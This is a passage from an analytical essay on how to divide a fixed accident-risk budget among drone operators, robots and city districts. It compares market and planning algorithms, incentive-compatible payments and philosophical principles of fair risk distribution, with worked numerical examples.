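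Some related proposals involve real money. In *Risk-limiting, Market-based Power Dispatch and Pricing*, Yo, Ono and colleagues let power stations earn revenue by promising to absorb unexpected changes in electricity demand. In their example, three stations commit to cover 20%, 30% and 50% of any deviation from the forecast. If demand is 20 megawatt-hours higher than forecast, they generate an extra 4, 6 and 10 megawatt-hours. A station that accepts more of the uncertainty earns more, because uncertainty here is a burden. Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2008) propose a market in risk inside an organisation to decide how freely employees may share information. They argue that the right incentives would lead an employee to choose what is best for the organisation.

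The power stations are self-interested, but Yo and colleagues assume that each treats the market price as fixed. A large station could do better by considering how its own offer moves the price.

### Vehicles that can get in each other's way

MIRA assumes that a vehicle's cost depends only on its own share of the risk budget. This fails when drones have to avoid one another, because one drone's route may block another's. Demand for risk may also jump as its price changes. Suppose two identical operators under a 1% limit can each choose a short route with a risk of 0.6% or a long one with 0.1%. The lowest-cost plan within the limit gives one operator the short route and the other the long one. At a low price both prefer the short route, for a total of 1.2%, and at a high price both prefer the long one. At the price in between, neither has a preference, so the price alone can't determine which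 operator takes which route.

*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) deals with both difficulties. Their robots navigate from camera images, using a map of waypoints and learned estimates of how long and how risky each connection is. A standard planner finds a route for each robot and adds restrictions wherever two routes collide. Whenever a robot can't find a route within its share of the risk, a second procedure changes the shares. They test two versions of that procedure.

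EQUIRIS, short for "equitable risk-bounded search", moves unused risk to the robots that need it. It calculates the least risk each robot could take and still reach its goal. A robot whose share is below that minimum has a deficit, and the others have a surplus. If the surpluses cover the deficits, EQUIRIS raises each robot with a deficit to its minimum and takes the difference from the others in a fixed order.

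For example, suppose three robots each start with a third of a 1% risk budget but need at least 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.1%. The first robot is short by 0.17 percentage points. EQUIRIS takes the full amount from the second robot, leaving shares of 0.5%, 0.17% and 0.33%. The third robot loses nothing only because it comes later in the list. "Equitable" here means only that robots with slack help to repair a plan that would otherwise fail.

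WALRIS, named after the Walrasian auction, searches for a price for risk. It first checks whether the budget covers everyone's minimum and whether it is large enough for everyone to take the shortest route. If the budget falls between those two amounts, each robot tries its current share, a slightly larger one and a slightly smaller one, and picks the one with the lowest sum of route length and priced risk. WALRIS then raises or lowers the price by repeatedly halving an interval, for up to 20 rounds, and keeps the best split found that fits the budget. The method can handle jumps in demand because it doesn't need a price at which demand matches the budget exactly.

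Parimi and Williams generated 1,500 problems in a simple two-dimensional world and four simulated indoor scenes, with 5 or 10 robots and three levels of difficulty. For each problem, they used a standard planner to find one solution with the least total risk and another with the shortest routes. They tested each problem with five risk budgets, ranging from the first solution's risk to the second's. A run succeeded if the robots avoided collisions and stayed within the budget.

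At the tightest budget, EQUIRIS succeeded in 74% of cases in the two-dimensional world and 76% in the indoor scenes. That budget equals the risk of a plan the standard planner had already found, so the failures don't show that the task was impossible. WALRIS did better at this budget, although Parimi and Williams give no matching figure in their text. With a medium or large budget, it also found shorter routes than EQUIRIS. Both succeeded almost every time once the budget was slightly looser. Neither is guaranteed to find a workable split when one exists, or to find the best one.

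A separate test used WALRIS with 10 robots on the hard problems in two of the environments. When every robot kept a fixed tenth of the budget, the success rate was zero at every budget. When the planner could change the shares, starting with equal or unequal shares made almost no difference. Under a fixed split, one robot that needs more than a tenth is enough to make the whole plan fail, so the zero is not very surprising. The result is good evidence against fixed equal shares for teams with very unequal tasks, but it has little bearing on three districts that could each manage with a third of the budget.

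The risk budget in these results limits a learned score, not a certified probability of an accident. In the tests, a position at the edge of an obstacle scores 2, and the score falls with distance until it reaches zero beyond a set radius. The "risk" of a route is the sum of learned estimates of these scores. In one indoor example, the total for a competing method is 20.2, which could not be a probability. Parimi and Williams acknowledge that the budget limits only predicted risk, and that a guarantee would require checking the estimates against actual failure rates. A robot that stays within such a budget could therefore be much more dangerous than its score suggests, though the results are still useful evidence about how to divide a scarce quantity.

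They also suggest that a user who finds a plan too risky for one robot can tighten the total budget to get a more balanced result. This may work on a particular map, but not always. In the running example, halving the budget lowers A's share from 0.8% to 0.4%, which is still 80% of the total.

### What an operator gains by exaggerating

So far, we have assumed that every planner reports its demand honestly. Robots with one owner have no reason to misreport it, but competing companies do. If payments exist only in the calculation, an operator can get a larger share of the risk budget for free by claiming that safety is very expensive for it.

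Suppose B has a true coefficient of 1 but behaves as if it were 8. It can do this without stating a coefficient, by asking for 8/p at every price p. The apparent coefficients of A, B and C are now 8, 8 and 1, and the price settles at 1,700. B's share rises from 0.1% to 0.47%, A's falls from 0.8% to 0.47%, and C's falls to 0.06%. B's cost falls by 1.5, but the other two parties' costs rise by a combined 4.8, so the true total cost rises from 52.4 to 55.7.

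A and C would soon learn to do the same. If the city rejects any coefficient above 8 as implausible, every operator's best choice is to report 8. The price method then splits the budget into equal thirds and saves nothing.

The 1% limit holds whatever the operators claim about their costs, because the shares still add up to 1%. An operator that lies about its accident risk is more dangerous. If B has a share of 0.1% but flies routes with a risk of 0.5%, the total could reach 1.4%. Charging for risk would give operators a new reason to understate it, so a city that sells shares also needs a way to inspect the flights.

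### Charging for shares

Charging the operators for their shares is the obvious remedy for exaggeration. If B actually had to pay the price of 1,700, its share of 0.47% would cost it 8, whereas the share it would get by reporting honestly would have cost 1. B would pay 7 more to save 1.5, so it would lose by exaggerating.

However, real payments can give operators a reason to understate their needs instead of exaggerating them. Suppose the city asks each operator how much money it wants to spend and divides the risk in proportion. If A, B and C ignored their effect on the price, they would offer 8, 1 and 1, which gives the cheapest split. But A buys so much of the risk that it can lower the price by offering less. If B and C still offer 1 each, A does best to offer only about 3.1. Its share falls to 0.61%, which adds 2.2 to its costs, but it pays 4.9 less for the risk.

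Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, analyse this rule for users of a communication link. Each user offers a payment and receives capacity in proportion to it. If users take the price as given, the total benefit is as large as possible, a result that Johari and Tsitsiklis credit to Frank Kelly. If users anticipate their effect on the price, each one counts only a fraction of its benefit from extra capacity. That fraction equals the share of the link that other users hold, so a user with half of the link counts half of the benefit. Large users therefore hold back more than small users, who end up with too much capacity.

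Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the resulting equilibrium, in which no user can gain by changing only its own offer, still provides at least three quarters of the best possible total benefit. In the worst case, one user would gain 1 from the whole link, while each of a very large number of small users would gain about half as much from it. The best allocation gives the whole link to the first user, for a total of 1. In equilibrium, the first user gets only half of the link, worth 0.5, and the small users share the other half, worth 0.25, for a total of 0.75.

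The theorem assumes that each user's benefit is measured in money, rises smoothly with its share at a rate that never increases, and isn't negative when the share is zero. The running example breaks the last condition because an operator's cost becomes infinite as its share approaches zero, so the three-quarters guarantee doesn't cover it. One way to restore the guarantee would be to give every operator a small free share and sell only the rest, so that the benefit starts at zero and grows with each purchase. The guarantee would then apply to the savings from the purchased share.

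Strategic bidding does little harm in the example, even without the guarantee. When all three operators anticipate their effect on the price, they offer about 2.9, 0.8 and 0.8.

| | A's share | B's share | C's share | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 57.0 |
| Honest demands | 0.80% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 52.4 |
| B exaggerates, nobody pays | 0.47% | 0.47% | 0.06% | 55.7 |
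| Everyone pays and bids strategically | 0.64% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 53.1 |

*On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013) credits Roberts and Postlewaite with showing that a trader's incentive to manipulate the price vanishes as the economy grows. This result offers little help to a city with three operators, one of which wants 80% of the budget. Guarantees can also be weaker for goods that come in whole units, such as flight slots. For such markets, *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (2015) cites a result that the best possible total value is at most four times the equilibrium total, provided that nobody bids more than a good is worth to them and that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another.

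### Payments that make honesty the best policy

*Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments* remove the incentive for operators to overstate or understate their costs. Each operator reports its costs, and the city chooses the split with the lowest reported total. Each operator then pays the difference between the others' total reported cost under the chosen split and what that total would have been if the operator had not taken part.

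Without A, B and C could have 0.5% each, at a combined cost of 10.6. With A, they have 0.1% each, at a combined cost of 13.8. A therefore pays the difference, 3.2. The same calculation gives a payment of 0.9 each for B and C.

If B now reports 8 again, its larger share still saves it 1.5, but its payment rises from 0.9 to 5.7. This leaves B 3.2 worse off, exactly the amount the lie adds to the true total cost. Because the payment makes each operator bear the full effect of its report on everyone, an operator minimises its own bill by helping the city find the cheapest split. Honest reporting is therefore its best choice whatever the others report, which is a stronger guarantee than Johari and Tsitsiklis's equilibrium provides.

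This requires the city to collect each operator's complete cost function, where a simple sale needs only a single offer from each. The city must also solve the whole problem once with everyone and once more without each operator in turn, or nine times for eight operators. It also requires that operators care only about their own costs and payments, and even then two of them may gain by coordinating their reports. The city can't simply hand the money back, because a refund that depends on an operator's own report would change what that operator wants to report.

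The hardest condition for automated planning to meet is that the city must find the split with the lowest total reported cost. A heuristic such as WALRIS may miss it, and an operator could then gain by submitting a false report that steers the search towards a result it prefers. MIRA can find the exact optimum when the costs are convex and the vehicles don't interfere with one another. In crowded airspace with obstacles, a city may have to choose between a planner that finishes in time and a payment rule that reliably rewards truthful reports.

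## Who ends up exposed under the cheapest split

When A, B and C are districts again, the cheapest split puts most of the risk on district A. Its residents face a 0.8% chance of a drone coming down in their district in each period, compared with 0.1% in B and in C. A gets the largest share because it is the most expensive district to protect, so the operator saves the most money by protecting it less.

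| | Cheapest split | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in A | 0.8% | 0.333% |
| Risk in B and in C | 0.1% each | 0.333% each |
| Total risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total cost | 52.4 | 57.0 |
| Chance of an accident in A within ten years | 62% | 33% |
| Chance of an accident in B within ten years | 11% | 33% |

(The last two rows assume that the period is a month, that months are independent, and that the operator uses every share in full.)

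Equal shares cost 8.8% more than the cheapest split. They cut A's risk by more than half but more than triple the risk in B and C. The total risk stays at 1%, so the choice between the two splits changes where accidents happen but not how many to expect.

A may bear most of the risk for reasons that have little to do with its residents. If A is hard to avoid because the operator built its depot next door, moving the depot next to B would shift most of the risk to B.

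### Two meanings of "efficient"

For engineers such as Ono and colleagues, the optimal or efficient split minimises the cost of the plan. Economists often call an outcome efficient, meaning Pareto efficient or *undominated*, if no alternative would make somebody better off without making anybody else worse off.

Suppose each district cares only about its own risk. If two splits both use the full 1%, neither can be better for every district, because a smaller share for one means a larger share for another. Every split that uses the full 1% is therefore undominated, including equal shares, the cheapest split, and a split that puts 0.9% on B, which nobody would propose.

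Including the operator, who cares about cost, doesn't narrow the choice. Switching from the cheapest split to equal shares is worse for the operator, and switching back is worse for A. Even a split that leaves some of the budget unused is undominated, because in this example making a district safer always raises the operator's cost. The criterion rules out wasteful plans, such as a detour that makes the trip longer and protects nobody, but it doesn't determine how to divide the risk between the districts.

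Minimising the total cost does pick out one split, but only because the calculation already contains a judgement about how much each district's risk matters. The 1% limit counts a tenth of a percent over A the same as a tenth of a percent over B. The limit therefore works like an equal penalty of 1,000 for an accident in any district. With a penalty of 2,400 for an accident in A and 300 for one in B or C, the cheapest plan would have equal shares. In fact, any split that gives each district some risk is the cheapest for some set of penalties. (The penalty for district i has to be c_i/δ_i.)

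Equal penalties are a reasonable choice, since they give the lowest total risk for the money. If the operator spent 52.4 on equal shares, each district would face a risk of 0.53%, and the total would be 1.58% instead of 1%. Anyone who prefers equal shares has to explain why the operator should pay eight times as much for the last small reduction in risk in A as for the same reduction in B. But A's residents can accept that the total is as low as possible for the money and still object to bearing 80% of it.

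### Could the savings compensate district A?

The operator saves 4.6 by moving from equal shares to the cheapest split. If part of that saving would be enough to compensate A's residents for the extra risk, everyone could gain from the move. Economists call a change a *Kaldor–Hicks improvement* if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do.

The move raises the chance of an accident in A by 0.467 percentage points. If A's residents regard an accident as a loss of 500, a payment of 2.3 would compensate them, and the operator would keep the other half of its saving. If they regard it as a loss of 2,000, they would need 9.3, which is twice what the operator saves. But B and C have become safer and could contribute. If they also regard an accident as a loss of 2,000, their extra safety is worth 9.3 to them, so they and the operator could together compensate A. Compensation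 is possible as long as the loss A assigns to an accident exceeds the loss B and C assign to it by no more than 985.

This is a good argument for moving to the cheapest split if district A is paid, and a much weaker one otherwise. The algorithms that find the split don't transfer money to A, and without a payment its residents face more risk than before. Paying for damage after a crash doesn't replace that payment, because residents who face the extra risk but never suffer a crash get nothing.

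The result can also depend on the starting point. Suppose A's residents would demand 10 to accept the extra risk but could afford only 2 to get rid of it, and leave B and C aside. Starting from equal shares, the operator's saving of 4.6 is too small to compensate A, so equal shares stay. Starting from the cheapest split, A's residents can't make up the 4.6 that the operator would lose, so the cheapest split stays. The gap between the two sums is likely to matter most where residents are poor. (The economist Tibor Scitovsky pointed out an even odder possibility, in which the winners could compensate the losers for a change and then also for its reversal.)

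A stricter rule would count the losses that people actually suffer. *Conformal Risk Sharing* (Kazlauskaite, 2026) develops one for groups that share the cost of rare events, such as insurance pools or energy cooperatives. Each member keeps part of their own costs and puts the rest into the pool. The method uses past data to calculate a cap that each member's bill should exceed with at most a stated probability. It then compares this cap with the member's cap without pooling. Pooling goes ahead only if the weighted sum of the increases in members' caps stays below a set fraction of the average cap without pooling. Otherwise, everyone continues to bear their own costs.

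Decreases don't count in this sum, so gains for B and C can't cancel a loss for A. The same rule can apply to the districts, with risks in place of bills and equal shares as the baseline. With equal weights and a limit of 10%, A's share could rise from 0.333% to 0.433% at most. At that share, the total cost would be 55.3, achieving about two fifths of the possible saving. The cheapest split would pass only if the limit were 47% or more.

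The rule limits only the total harm, so one member could suffer all of it. In a pool of 100 equally weighted households with a limit of 10%, one household's cap could rise by ten times the average cap. A limit of zero would prevent this, but Kazlauskaite notes that it is typically infeasible with limited data. An insurance pool also has a practical reason to protect its members, because they can leave if they are worse off, while A's residents can't move their houses away from the flight path.

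### Doing best within a budget

*On Fairness of Systemic Risk Measures* (Biagini, Fouque and colleagues, 2019) gives a different argument that an optimal allocation is fair, for banks that pay into a common fund. A regulator looks for the smallest fund that keeps the banking system acceptably safe, as measured by the sum of the banks' expected utilities. The fund later pays out amounts that vary by bank, depending on what has happened to them. The calculation also produces prices for money in each possible future, and each bank contributes the value of its payout at those prices.

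Biagini and colleagues argue that a bank can consider this fair because no other payout within its budget would give it a higher expected utility. But the budgets come from the same optimisation, which divides the fund to maximise the sum of the utilities. A bank could be satisfied with what it gets for its budget and still think the budget is wrong.

The follow-up paper, *Systemic Optimal Risk Transfer Equilibrium* (Biagini, Doldi and colleagues, 2019), compares a system-wide optimisation that sets each party's budget with an older model by Hans Bühlmann, in which the budgets are fixed beforehand. Both give undominated results. In Bühlmann's model, every party is also better off than it would be without the exchange, but the result of the system-wide optimisation "lacks Individual Rationality", which means that a party can end up worse off than if it had stayed out.

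In one example of the follow-up paper's formula, two parties face no risk and have no extra money to distribute. Their utilities from an amount x are 1 − e^(−x) and 1 − e^(−2x). The sum of their utilities is highest when the first party gives the second 0.23 and gets nothing in return. After this transfer, each party is doing the best it can within its budget.

The drone example has the same problem. Suppose A, B and C are operators who buy risk at a price of 1,000. An operator with 8 to spend on risk buys 0.8%, and an operator with 1 to spend buys 0.1%, so under the cheapest split each does the best it can with its budget. If each had 3.3 to spend, each would buy 0.333%, and that would also be the best it could do. With only one good to buy, every split satisfies this condition for some set of budgets, so the condition can't show that the cheapest one is fair. (It means more for the banks,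 which can trade money in one possible future for money in another.)

For districts, it isn't even clear what the budget is. Under the cheapest split, the operator spends 38.6 on protecting A and 6.9 on each of the others, so A might seem favored to someone who looks only at spending. But A has the highest risk under this split, and it would still have the highest risk, at 11%, if the operator spent the same total equally, 17.5 on each district.

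The 2019 fairness paper also contains a criterion that seems more useful here. If a freer way of sharing risk lowers the banks' total contribution, each bank's own contribution should fall too. Biagini and colleagues consider it unfair if a bank's contribution rises instead, and they prove that their allocation meets the criterion for one family of utility functions. The cheapest split fails a similar test. Dropping the requirement of equal shares lowers the total cost but makes A's residents worse off. If A, B and C are operators, B and C are worse off instead.

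Other researchers in finance use "fair" differently. *Fair Estimation of Capital Risk Allocation* (Bielecki, Cialenco and colleagues, 2019) points out that any set of numbers with the right total is an allocation, so fairness has to be an additional condition. Under the paper's condition, each part of a portfolio must set aside its average loss in the scenario that is worst for the whole portfolio. If two trading desks lose 8 and 2 on average in the worst 1% of outcomes for their bank, they set aside 8 and 2, so the desk that contributes more to the danger sets aside more. This rule is sensible for trading desks, but it doesn't support giving A 80% of the risk, because A's residents don't fly the drones and so don't contribute to the danger.

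### Lowering the total

Parimi and Williams suggest tightening the total budget when a plan is unbalanced. This makes A safer but still leaves it with 80% of the risk, because the cheapest split is 8:1:1 at every budget. The gap between A and each of the other two does shrink, from 0.7 percentage points at a budget of 1% to 0.35 at a budget of 0.5%.

Tightening the total is also an expensive way to protect A, because the operator has to pay for extra safety in B and C as well.

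| Arrangement | Risk in A | Risk in B and in C | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest split of 1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 52.4 |
| Budget of 1%, with A capped at 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 54.4 |
| Cheapest split of 0.625% | 0.5% | 0.063% | 57.1 |
| Equal shares of 1% | 0.333% | 0.333% | 57.0 |
| Cheapest split of 0.417% | 0.333% | 0.042% | 61.2 |

To bring A's risk down to 0.333%, the operator can switch to equal shares or tighten the total to 0.417%. Tightening adds nearly twice as much to the cost as switching, but it makes everyone safer. A city mainly worried about A could protect it for less by capping A's share.

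The ratio is constant because the formula is logarithmic. If the cost were instead proportional to the safety margin, with bell-curve disturbances and the same coefficients, A's share of the budget would fall from 83% to 82% as the total fell from 1% to 0.1%. This shift is in the direction Parimi and Williams describe, but it is tiny.

Tightening the budget can make the split more uneven. The three robots from earlier need at least 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.1% risk to reach their goals. With a budget of 1%, the first robot can reach its goal with half of the total. With a budget of 0.7%, every robot gets exactly its minimum, and the first bears 71% of the risk. The experiments by Parimi and Williams measure success rates, travel time and total risk, but not the balance between robots, so they provide no evidence on whether tightening makes the split more or less even.

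### Counting constraints, districts or residents

Giving every constraint an equal share of the risk budget allots more risk to districts with more constraints. Suppose A has eight constraints, one for each of its neighbourhoods, and B and C have one each. Each of the ten constraints then gets 0.1%. A's total risk is at most 0.8% (less if one accident can violate several of its constraints), and B and C have 0.1% each, exactly as in the cheapest split. An equal share for each district would give A 0.333%.

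If A's residents list eight places for drones to avoid, an equal split by clause more than doubles the total risk allowed for the district. They would do better to submit a single requirement that covers all eight. Operators have the opposite incentive, because they want larger shares. If each company got an equal share, a company could gain by splitting itself into eight subsidiaries. Parimi and Williams begin with an equal share for each robot, so a company that owned seven of ten robots would start with 70% of the budget.

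Counting districts avoids the problem with clauses, but the result depends on where the boundaries are. If B and C merged, each of the two remaining districts would get 0.5%, so A's risk would rise from 0.333% to 0.5% even though only the boundary between B and C had changed.

Counting residents can reverse the comparison. Suppose A has 8,000 homes, B and C have 1,000 each, and a falling drone is equally likely to hit any home in the district. Under the cheapest split, every home has a one in a million chance of being hit. Under equal shares, the chance is one in 300,000 for a home in B and one in 2.4 million for a home in A. A's residents would have a weak case against the cheapest split if the only harm was damage to the home that the drone hit. Their case would be stronger if a single crash could cut power to the whole district, because each of them would face the full 0.8% risk.

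## Principles for a fair distribution of risk

Philosophers and risk analysts have proposed several rules for deciding how much risk each person or group should bear. The three districts' shares vary considerably depending on the rule used.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total expected harm (the cheapest split) | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 52.44 |
| Cheapest split with no district above 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 54.37 |
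| Equal probability times harm, if a failure in C is ten times as harmful | 0.476% | 0.476% | 0.048% | 55.77 |
| Equal exposure | 0.333% | 0.333% | 0.333% | 57.04 |
| Taking turns with the 0.8% share (averages) | 0.333% | 0.333% | 0.333% | 62.15 |

Reciprocity and contractualism also bear on the question, but they need more information about the residents than the example has given so far.

### The lowest total harm

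Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by how bad it would be, added up over everyone. If an accident is equally bad in all three districts, the cheapest split gives the lowest expected harm for the money. Utilitarians commonly judge risky choices by expected harm, and so do most professional risk analysts.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the usual argument for minimising expected deaths. Suppose a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance largely evens out, so a government that makes seat belts compulsory can be fairly sure of saving about 100 lives a year. The argument is weaker for rare events. A fleet operating at a limit of a 1% chance of an accident each month would have one about every eight years, so it could take decades for the average to be a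 useful guide to what a resident experiences. A national regulator overseeing a hundred such fleets would see about one accident a month, so it could rely on the average.

Even then, only the number of accidents evens out. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

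The example is less decisive than it looks, since sparing the repairman adds about nine expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) has a cleaner case, a choice between a 90% risk of death for one person and a 1% risk for each of a hundred people. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so minimising them still means exposing one person to the 90% risk, but it prevents only 0.1 expected deaths.

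The economist John Harsanyi defended adding up harms in this way. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they will be, each with an equal chance of being anyone. Somebody with an equal chance of living in A, B or C faces an average risk of 0.333% under every split that uses the full 1%, so they may as well choose the cheapest. The Encyclopedia objects that real disputes about risk involve a different kind of uncertainty. The residents of A know where they live, and they never had a two-in-three chance of living somewhere safer.

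The cheapest split no longer minimises expected harm if accidents differ in severity. Suppose C contains a hospital, and a failure there does ten times as much harm as one in A or B. Shares proportional to c_i/h_i, where h_i is the harm of a failure in district i, then minimise expected harm for a given cost. At the same cost as the cheapest split, 52.44, the operator could set shares of 1.01%, 0.13% and 0.013% for A, B and C. Expected harm would fall by a third, but the chance of at least one failure could rise to 1.15%, which breaks the joint limit. A limit on the probability of any failure ignores severity, so it can prevent an operator from reducing expected harm.

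### Equal exposure

Suppose the operator can remove a little risk from either A or B. Under the cheapest split, B's residents face only an eighth of A's risk, so A's residents seem to have the stronger claim. An operator who applies this argument repeatedly will move risk out of A until all three districts have 0.333%.

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that a preference for equal risks implies accepting a larger chance of many deaths together. To see why, take two people whose risks of dying are independent, one equal to p + e and the other to p − e. Giving both a risk of p changes the possible outcomes as follows:

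| | Unequal risks | Equal risks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both die | p² − e² | p² | +e² |
| Neither dies | (1 − p)² − e² | (1 − p)² | +e² |
| Exactly one dies | the rest | the rest | −2e² |

If two people's risks are made equal without changing the expected number of deaths, some of the chance of one death turns into equal chances of none and two. Someone who prefers the equal risks and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths must prefer a coin toss between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death. Keeney calls this attitude risk prone. It conflicts with *catastrophe aversion*, the wish to avoid many deaths at once even when the expected number is the same.

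If accidents in the three districts are independent, the chance that at least two districts have one in the same period is about 17 in a million under the cheapest split and 33 in a million under equal shares. Equal shares roughly double this chance, but it remains tiny compared with the total risk of 1%.

Broome (1982) argues in *Technical Note—Equity in Risk Bearing* that Keeney's conclusion about risk proneness is invalid, because the standard utility functions behind it are incompatible with valuing fairness. Someone who wants equal risks for the sake of fairness cares about who bears the risks, which a count of deaths leaves out. They can consistently prefer equal shares and still dread two accidents happening together, although independent accidents would coincide more often under equal shares.

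That increase depends on the risks being independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) considers two people with independent risks of 50% and 25%, so the chance that both die is 12.5%. Suppose a policy instead gives each a risk of 37.5%. The chance that both die then rises to 37.5% if their deaths always coincide, and falls to zero if they never do. An operator that grounds its whole fleet after the first accident could therefore choose equal shares without making multiple accidents more likely.

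Surveys disagree about how much people mind deaths that occur together. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* compares one certain death among N people, with the victim not yet identified, with an independent risk of 1/N for each person. It suggests that most people are averse to catastrophes and don't favour equity in this comparison. Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, also review later research and find more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

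A more practical objection is that, for the same money, equal shares lead to nearly 60% more accidents than the cheapest split. An egalitarian can reply that if the operator spent 57.04 on the cheapest split, district A would still face a 0.5% risk while the other districts would be far safer than they need to be. This reply seems reasonable if the difference is small, but becomes harder to defend as the number of extra accidents grows.

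A fairness rule must also specify whose risks should be equal. *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk* distinguishes equity between individuals from equity between groups. Suppose A has 2,000 homes, B and C have 4,000 each, and a falling drone damages only the home it hits. To give every home the same risk of one in a million, the districts need shares of 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.4%. This split costs 60.76, even more than equal district shares. In the earlier example, where A had 8,000 of the 10,000 homes, the lowest-cost split also gave every home the same risk. The cost of treating individuals equally therefore depends heavily on where they live. If an accident affects a whole district, equal district shares also give individuals equal risks.

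### Priority to the worst-off

A fleet that exposes every district to a 5% risk treats the districts equally, but few would call that an improvement on the cheapest split. *Prioritarians* avoid this problem because they give more weight to the safety of people who are worse off but do not value equality for its own sake.

The strictest form of priority is to make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as *maximin*. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people would choose this rule if they had to set up a society without knowing their place in it, or even how likely they were to end up in any given place. If all failures are equally harmful and the operator uses the whole budget, maximin gives each stakeholder an equal share. It can't determine the size of the budget, because a smaller budget would always improve the worst position further.

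A fair division also depends on the severity of failures. If a failure in C does ten times as much harm, equal probabilities leave C's residents with ten times the expected harm of the others. Equalising expected harm requires shares proportional to 1/h_i, or 10:10:1. Dividing the 1% budget this way gives A and B 0.476% each and C 0.048%, at a cost of 55.77. This is lower than the cost of equal shares because the cost of protecting C rises by less than the cost of protecting A falls.

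Strict priority can greatly increase total harm. If the operator spent the same 55.77 on minimising expected harm, the shares would be 0.72%, 0.09% and 0.009%, and total expected harm would be 37% lower, but A's residents would bear four fifths of the remaining harm. A prioritarian can accept some additional total harm to prevent that concentration, whereas maximin allows any amount of additional harm to other people for the slightest gain to the worst-off.

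A milder rule weights each additional bit of risk in proportion to the risk the district already bears. With equal severities, the cheapest way to apply it within the 1% budget is to make each district's share proportional to the square root of its cost coefficient. A then gets 0.586%, and B and C get 0.207% each. The cost is 53.48, only 2% above the minimum, but A's risk is about a quarter lower than under the minimum-cost split. Prioritarians and utilitarians probably disagree mostly about how much extra weight to give to districts that bear more risk, since even this modest weighting makes a considerable difference to A.

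Prioritarians also disagree about when to judge who is worse off. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012) compare an *ex ante* version, based on people's prospects before the outcome is known, with an *ex post* version, based on how their lives turn out. If the residents are otherwise equally well off, a family with a wrecked house is in the same position in A as in B, so the ex post version gives no reason to prefer an accident in one district to an accident in the other and would permit the cheapest split. Under the ex ante version, A's higher risk would itself count as a disadvantage. If A's residents were poorer, however, the ex post version would also give extra weight to protecting them, because an accident would leave them worse off than anyone else.

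Districts could exaggerate severity, much as operators could exaggerate their costs. If C claims that a failure would do ten times as much harm, its risk falls from 0.333% to 0.048%, and the risk in each of the other districts rises by 0.143 percentage points. A hospital can probably support such a claim with evidence, but if the city accepts it from every district, the shares become equal again.

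### A cap on each district's risk

Under a cap, the operator can choose the cheapest split of the risk budget that keeps every district's risk within a set limit. The argument for a cap is that people have a right not to face too much danger for other people's convenience, however large the total saving. Bernard and colleagues note that some criteria for managing public risks already limit the greatest risk to any individual.

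| Cap | A | B and C, each | Total cost | Increase over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% or more | 0.8% | 0.1% | 52.44 | 0% |
| 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.15% | 52.70 | 0.5% |
| 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 53.36 | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 54.37 | 3.7% |
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 55.79 | 6.4% |
| 0.333% | 0.333% | 0.333% | 57.04 | 8.8% |

The first reductions in A's risk cost little because, near the cheapest split, savings in B and C almost offset the extra cost of protecting A. Lowering A's risk from 0.8% to 0.7% costs only 0.26, while lowering it from 0.4% to 0.333% costs 1.25. A city that is unsure how much it values equality could therefore help A a lot with a moderate cap. If the cap is below 0.333%, the operator can no longer use the whole budget. A cap of 0.3%, for example, limits the total to 0.9%.

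A particular number is harder to justify. For deadly risks, Hansson reports that the most common proposed limits of concern are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. He notes that these figures describe what people accept, which may differ from what is acceptable. They also apply to one person's chance of dying, so they don't directly give a limit for a district. If a district has 5,000 homes and a drone is equally likely to hit any of them, capping the chance of a hit at 0.5% leaves each home with a one-in-a-million chance of being hit during the period. A particular resident's chance of dying would be lower.

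The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a deeper objection to such limits. Under traditional theories of rights, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Since these theories set no minimum size for a certain harm, it seems arbitrary to set a minimum probability for a serious one. Hansson agrees that rights theories provide no way of finding the limit, so it has to come from somewhere else. But he points out that a right against every risk, however small, would make society impossible, because anyone who drives through a town slightly raises its residents' chance of being killed.

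This objection weakens the claim that rights determine the cap, but not the case for having a cap. A speed limit of 50 is no more principled than one of 49, but it still protects people. A more serious weakness is that the cap ignores all differences in risk below it. With a cap of 0.5%, A has twice the risk of B, and A's residents may reasonably ask why.

### Exchanging risks and benefits

Hansson prefers to start from everyone's right not to be exposed to risk by others, which other considerations can override. The difficulty is to say when an exception is justified, and he tries several conditions in turn.

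The weakest condition for imposing a risk is that it brings a greater benefit to somebody. This allows one person to suffer for another's benefit, as in ordinary risk-benefit analysis. Requiring a greater benefit for the exposed person herself is too strict, because it would stop nearly all traffic. For example, a stranger who drives through Stockholm puts Hansson at risk without benefiting him.

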